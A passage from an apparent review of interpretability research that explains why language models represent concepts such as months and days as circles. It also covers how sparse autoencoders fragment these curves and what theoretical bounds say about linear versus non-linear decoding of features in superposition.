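Two other studies of recurrent models examined rotation, but neither tested whether a concept such as the month lies on a circle. Momeni and colleagues' LSTM seemed to rotate each sound's vector according to the sound's position, and Liang and Song showed that pretrained Mamba-3 models depend on the angles by which they rotate their state.

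The memory circuit that Koren and colleagues found in small Mamba models could store features arranged in a circle, such as the days of the week. If the state stores a day's vector as a value, reading it with the right key returns the same vector plus some interference. The circle should therefore survive storage as long as the interference is small compared with the distance between neighbouring days.

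The method that Engels and colleagues used on Mistral could test this, since it does not rely on attention. Researchers would fit a circle to a Mamba model's hidden states at the day's token, insert the point for another day and check whether the answer changes to match. The model would have to be large enough to solve the calendar problems, because GPT-2 had the circles but could not solve them.

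## Do curved features contradict linear representation?

The calendar circles contradict the claim that every feature has one dimension, but not the claim that hidden states are sums of feature vectors. Chris Olah of Anthropic argues that "linear" should refer to adding and scaling. Engels and colleagues, who found the circles, accept this in the revised version of their paper, and claim in its title only that some features are not "one-dimensionally" linear. The meaning of the word is therefore no longer much disputed, but it is less clear whether the curves in real models fit Olah's definition, and whether models also need codes that don't.

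### What the adding-and-scaling rule allows

Under Olah's rule, each point on a circle extends into a ray as its intensity grows. Each ray behaves like an ordinary one-dimensional feature with a fixed meaning, such as "Tuesday". Olah therefore thinks the older evidence from probes and steering vectors still holds. A probe for Tuesday detects one ray, whether or not that ray belongs to a curve. On this view, a circle is a continuous family of one-dimensional features, none more basic than the others.

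If the days of the week form a circle rather than seven unrelated features, the points between them should also have meaning. If a model represents midnight on Tuesday as a point between Tuesday and Wednesday, Olah would count that as evidence for a continuous feature. Engels and colleagues found this kind of evidence in weekend tokens, which lie between Saturday and Sunday.

The rule does exclude a coordinate stored along a single direction, such as a temperature with 10 degrees at 1 and 20 degrees at 2, because doubling the vector for 10 degrees changes its meaning to 20 degrees. The network could avoid this by moving the line away from the origin, with 10 degrees at (1, 1) and 20 degrees at (1, 2). Doubling the vector for 10 degrees then gives (2, 2), which is on the same ray and so still means 10 degrees. But to read the temperature at any intensity, a later layer would have to divide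 the second number by the first, which a linear map cannot do.

Olah considered adding a requirement that a linear function can approximately recover a feature's intensity. He left it out because he was not sure how to state it for curves or whether it belongs in the definition.

Direct tests of the scaling rule are rare. Engels and colleagues came closest when they inserted points at many distances from the centre of Mistral's circle and found that the answer depended on the angle. That fits the rule, although the centre of the circle need not be the zero point of the feature. The magnitude code in small GRUs clearly breaks the rule.

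### Ways to fail without a curve

The strong version of the hypothesis could be false even if every curve satisfied Olah's rule, because it also requires feature vectors to hold all of the model's knowledge. Sceptics doubt this on general grounds. A chess program with an internal copy of the board still has to choose a move on that copy, which is the problem it started with. Adding another internal representation only raises the same problem again, so at some point the program has to act without using one.

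AlphaZero, for example, chooses chess moves by searching through possible continuations. If it prefers one move because a long search ended better for that move, the reason lies in the search as a whole, and no single vector has to contain it. Language models do not run an explicit search of this kind, so this is only an analogy.

Another objection is that a longer list of features can describe a network less well, even when it reconstructs the activations very accurately. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes with six vectors, and adds one colour vector to one shape vector. A sparse autoencoder with spare capacity may instead learn nine vectors, one for each combination.

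By contrast, Lee and colleagues doubt that any result could refute the weak version. Their doubt is easy to justify for a small set of items, such as the average vectors of the twelve months in a model with 4,096 dimensions. Unless one of these vectors is a weighted sum of the others, a linear probe can be found that assigns them any chosen set of twelve numbers, whether their place in the calendar, their alphabetical rank or random values. A direction for the months is then guaranteed to exist, so finding one is informative only if a probe fitted on some months or sentences also works on others.

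### One curve, many dictionary vectors

As in the search for calendar circles, a sparse autoencoder can accurately describe a circle either with two dictionary vectors that are almost always active or with many that are each active for nearby points.

Two perpendicular unit vectors and a constant offset of (−1, −1) can exactly reconstruct every point on a circle of radius 1. The point at angle θ needs strengths of 1 + cos θ and 1 + sin θ, which are never negative, as the autoencoder requires.

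When only the nearest vector is active, the error with 7 evenly spaced vectors reaches 43% of the radius at points halfway between two of them. With 32 vectors, it never exceeds 10%. If two neighbouring vectors can be active together, even a handful of vectors can reconstruct every point exactly. A low reconstruction error therefore does not show which description an autoencoder has learned.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, call the two-vector solution capture, because a small fixed group of vectors spans the whole shape. They call the other solution tiling and divide it into two forms. In shattering, each vector covers its own patch and neighbouring patches barely overlap. In dilution, many vectors cover overlapping patches, several are active at each point, and no small group accounts for the shape.

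They prove that capture is possible under certain conditions. If *k* dictionary vectors span the shape's subspace, and no two vectors in the dictionary have a cosine similarity of 1/(2*k* − 1) or more, an ideal sparse decoder that reconstructs the shape well relies on those *k* vectors. For a circle the limit is 1/3. If a dictionary tiles the circle with 32 vectors, neighbours have a cosine similarity of 0.98, far above that limit. The proof also assumes that the right vectors are already in the dictionary, and its ideal decoder is a search procedure, whereas real autoencoders choose their active vectors in a single step. The result is therefore weak evidence about what training will find.

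To see what autoencoders learn in training, Bhalla and colleagues built data from known shapes. They placed 48 shapes, including circles, spheres, helices and line segments, at random orientations in a 128-dimensional space, and made each data point the sum of one point from each of four shapes. They then trained autoencoders with 512 dictionary vectors and varied how many could be active at once, from 3 to 25. Unrelated shapes shared the same vectors when few could be active, and dilution occurred when many could. The autoencoders captured the shapes best between these extremes.

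The paper is less clear about the best number of active vectors. Reconstruction from small groups of vectors peaked at about four active vectors, but the groups were cleanest at about 8 to 16. The higher range is easier to explain because the shapes need 2.6 dimensions on average, so four shapes need about ten.

### What trained autoencoders lose

Bhalla and colleagues then trained five kinds of sparse autoencoder on hidden states from layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, using 500 million tokens of text. They examined nine concepts, including days, years, temperatures, ages and colours. For each concept, they added dictionary vectors one at a time and measured how much of the concept's shape the vectors could rebuild together. The score kept rising well after there were more vectors than the shape has dimensions, so the autoencoders were diluting each shape across more vectors than it needed.

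Years are an example of dilution. Some vectors were active for a particular last digit, and so once every ten years, while others were active for a particular decade. No single vector represented a year or the curve.

This fragmentation causes problems for steering. On a circle of seven days, adding the vector for Thursday to the state for Wednesday gives a point at an angle midway between the two, but 1.8 times as far from the centre as any real day. Bhalla and colleagues argue that fragmentation explains why steering with single dictionary vectors has often worked badly, and why automatic descriptions of single vectors can mislead. They did not test this explanation by comparing the two kinds of steering on the same concept.

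Their comparison of autoencoders is stronger evidence that the curve is the more basic object. Different autoencoders described the same shape with different patches. The dictionary vectors they learned matched only weakly, but when the researchers compared how the vectors responded to points on one particular curve, the autoencoders agreed closely.

One can try to reassemble the shape from its patches afterwards. Bhalla and colleagues found that cosine similarity, the measure that Engels and colleagues used, did not separate vectors for colours, days and temperatures, but a statistical model borrowed from physics did. The model estimates how much the activity of one vector raises or lowers the chance that another is active, controlling for how often each is active and for the rest of the dictionary. The vectors of a group tend to be active together in capture, but they exclude one another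 in shattering because a point lies on only one patch.

The test used only three vectors for each of three concepts. The method also found a curve nobody had looked for, tracking the degree of measurement uncertainty in scientific text. Engels and colleagues may thus have found few irreducible features partly because cosine similarity misses some of them. But Bhalla and colleagues regard their own method as a workaround too, since dilution blurs the groups.

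### Why months form a circle

Autoencoders do not create these shapes, because they also appear in plots of the raw hidden states. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive them from how often words appear near each other. The derivation concerns word embeddings, simple models that learn one vector per word from such counts. For the months it works as follows:

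1. **Count pairs of words.** Let *P*ᵢⱼ be how often words *i* and *j* occur close together, and *P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ how often they would do so by chance. The model works with the table *M*ᵢⱼ = (*P*ᵢⱼ − *P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ) / ½(*P*ᵢⱼ + *P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ). The entry is 0 for a pair that occurs together as often as chance predicts, and 1 for a pair that does so three times as often.
2. **Find the symmetry.** In Wikipedia, the entry for two months depends mainly on how far apart they are. January and March have about the same entry as June and August. Moving every month forward by one therefore leaves the table almost unchanged.
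3. **Find the table's main patterns.** These are its eigenvectors, as in the four-node chain of the geometric memory. When a table looks the same after every shift, its eigenvectors are waves around the calendar, and each wave comes as a pair, a cosine and a sine.
4. **Rank the waves.** Nearby months have high entries and distant months low ones, so the entries change slowly around the year. Slow waves therefore have the largest eigenvalues.
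5. **Read off the vectors.** Embedding models of this kind learn the patterns with the largest eigenvalues, each scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue. The slowest wave gives each month the coordinates cos θ and sin θ, where θ is its angle on the calendar. These coordinates form a circle.

Suppose a month's entry with itself is 1 and the entry falls by a factor of 0.7 for each month of separation. The largest eigenvalue, 5.00, belongs to a pattern that is the same for every month and so does not distinguish them. The once-a-year cosine and sine have eigenvalues of 2.05 each, the twice-a-year pair 0.57 each, and all the others are below 0.4. The once-a-year pair spans the plane of the circle, which therefore contains 59% of the variation among the months. The faster waves bend the circle out of this plane, which explains the ripples that Gurnee and colleagues saw in Claude's character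 count.

Years do not wrap around, so their table has edges. Karkada and colleagues derive the waves for this case too and get an open curve. They explain that a linear probe can still read the year from this curve because a weighted sum of waves can approximate a straight line, and the approximation improves as the probe uses more waves. For a one-dimensional concept, their bound on the squared error is roughly inversely proportional to the number of waves. The vectors can therefore lie on a curve and still allow an accurate linear readout.

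The predicted shapes matched those in the hidden states of large language models and in word embeddings trained on Wikipedia. The match in language models is good evidence about where the shapes come from, but the proof does not cover these models, because their vectors depend on context. For example, "May" can be a month or a verb, and when a prompt made its meaning clear, the arrangement of the months became more circular from layer to layer, which the theory does not explain.

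### Removing the pairs of months

If the circle came only from the table entries that pair one month with another, deleting those entries should destroy it. Karkada and colleagues deleted them from a Wikipedia table of 25,000 words and computed embeddings with 1,000 dimensions. The months, excluding "May", still formed a circle in the right order, and the products of their vectors closely matched the deleted entries.

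The information came from other words. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", while "beach" occurs more often near "August". The circle reappeared when Karkada and colleagues kept only the months and a handful of strongly seasonal words, but not when they used the numbers "one" to "seventeen" instead of the seasonal words.

The deletion matters little because many other words follow the same seasonal pattern. If 1,000 words vary with the season in the same way as the months in the example, the once-a-year patterns have estimated eigenvalues of about 165. The largest eigenvalue of the deleted block of 144 entries is only 5, so removing the block shifts the pattern by a few percent. The recovery also requires compression, because an embedding with as many dimensions as words could reproduce the table with its deleted entries, whereas a smaller one keeps only the broad patterns.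 The same thing happened in the four-node chain, where A and C got a positive score that no training example supplied.

The paper's abstract describes this test as removing all sentences that contain two months, but the experiment edited the table instead. Deleting the sentences would also change how often the months occur with their other words, so the outcome could differ somewhat. The study did not include retraining a large language model on the altered text.

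### When interference helps

Karkada and colleagues explain the shape through the statistics of text. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* finds a similar circle by studying superposition, in which feature directions overlap. Researchers usually treat this overlap as a source of error. In the paper, a small network learns to compress a list of which of 10,000 words occur in a Wikipedia passage, and then to rebuild the list.

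When two words often occur together, overlap between their vectors can help. Suppose the vectors for "December" and "Christmas" each have a squared length of 0.6, and their dot product is 0.4. When both words are present, the reading for "Christmas" is 0.6 + 0.4 = 1, the correct value. When only "December" is present, the reading is 0.4, which the network can remove with a threshold, as in the pentagon. Words related to the Beatles worked like this in the trained network. It could hardly rebuild "Beatles" when the word appeared alone, but in 81% of the test passages containing it, the other words improved the result.

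The months formed a circle in this network too, with seasonal words such as "Christmas" and "summer" next to the months they occur with. A linear decoder recovered which months were present almost perfectly (an *R*² of 0.98), although no month's vector was perpendicular to the others.

Whether features formed a circle depended on how tightly the network had to compress them. In a test with 12 artificial features whose correlations ran in a cycle, the network arranged them in a circle when it had fewer than 6 dimensions and in opposite pairs when it had 6 to 10. With 12 dimensions, each feature had its own perpendicular direction. In the Wikipedia network, the months stopped forming a circle as the width increased, while the Roman numerals were still in order. Weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, brought back clusters of related words in a wide network. It favours shared directions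 because they need shorter vectors overall.

Correlations cannot explain every circle, however. Small networks trained on modular addition form circles although no two numbers in their data are correlated. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* attributes these circles to value-coding features, which store a quantity the network needs for a calculation, such as a cosine or a coordinate. In the paper's city experiment, a network learned to give the direction from one of 1,000 American cities to another. A linear probe could read the coordinates of cities outside its own training data. Keeping only the coordinate directions lowered the network's accuracy from 97.9% to 93.2%, while removing them lowered it to 22.4%.

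The same circle can therefore either fit or contradict the claim that features are one-dimensional. In the Wikipedia network, each month has its own direction, and the twelve directions lie around a circle because of how the words occur together. This is compatible with one-dimensional features. But if a model treats the angle as a continuous quantity and responds sensibly to points between the months, it has a feature that needs the whole plane. A plot does not distinguish these cases, but interventions at points between the months can.

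### How many features fit, and how to read them

Curved features do not show that models need to give up adding and scaling, but a shortage of dimensions might. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* examines how many dimensions a network needs to hold *m* features as a sum when at most *k* are active at once, and compares two ways of reading them back.

If any decoding method is allowed, about *k*·log(*m*/*k*) dimensions are enough. This is a classical result from compressed sensing, a field of signal processing. The decoder searches for the combination of features with the smallest total strength that produces the observed state, and this search is not linear.

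Linear decoding reads each feature with one fixed probe, whose result must be close to the feature's true value for every allowed combination of features. The paper proves that about *k*²·log *m* dimensions are enough and that at least about (*k*²/log *k*)·log(*m*/*k*) are necessary. The squared term arises because the interference from *k* active features can add up in the same direction. To keep the total below a tolerance ε, each overlap has to stay below ε/*k*, and by the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma the number of dimensions then grows with the square of *k*/ε.

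The table evaluates these formulas for a million features, using natural logarithms and setting all constant factors to 1, so only the way the numbers grow is meaningful.

| Features active at once | Enough for non-linear decoding | Necessary for linear decoding | Enough for linear decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50 | 143 | 221 |
| 8 | 94 | 361 | 884 |
| 16 | 177 | 1,020 | 3,537 |

The gap remains even if the probe has a threshold and an activation function. The paper proves that the lower bound also holds when features are either present or absent and the probe only has to classify them. A single neuron, although non-linear, therefore cannot decode the features well enough, and the network needs something closer to a search, or several steps that each remove part of the state.

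The result also weakens arguments based on the angles between stored vectors. The vector that stores a feature has to be nearly perpendicular to the probes for other features, but not to the vectors that store them. For example, suppose (1, 0) stores "cat" and (0.8, 0.6) stores "happy", which are only 37° apart. The probe (1, −1.33) returns 1 for "cat" and 0 for "happy", and the probe (0, 1.67) does the reverse. However, these probes are longer than the stored vectors, so they amplify any noise. The paper shows that limits on the vectors' lengths restrict how far a network can use this arrangement.

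The gap does not show that models need non-linear codes. In both cases the state is a sum of feature vectors, so Olah's rule can hold, and only the way the features are read differs. The bounds also cover the worst combination of features, while interference partly cancels on typical inputs. Mamba's recall circuit reads its state linearly, and the memory it needs grows in proportion to the number of pairs, not to its square. The GRU that did not receive its own output stored up to nine of 270 possible combinations of token and position in 64 dimensions. The formula for guaranteed linear decoding gives about 450 dimensions, yet a linear probe recovered the entire sequence 89% of the time.

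Features in real text are also correlated, which could make interference worse or better. If the features that overlap most also tend to be active together, their interference adds up, but a model can arrange them so that this helps, as in the Wikipedia network.

The advantage of non-linear decoding therefore depends on how many features are active at once, and nobody has a reliable count for a large language model. Bhalla and colleagues' autoencoders for Llama mostly used 64, 128 or 256 active vectors per token, but the researchers chose those numbers. The numbers also overstate how many features are active, because of dilution, where several vectors represent one point on a curve. The lower bound does not apply to 64 active features out of the 32,768 in the smaller dictionaries, because it would require an error tolerance above about 6, and feature values never exceed 1.
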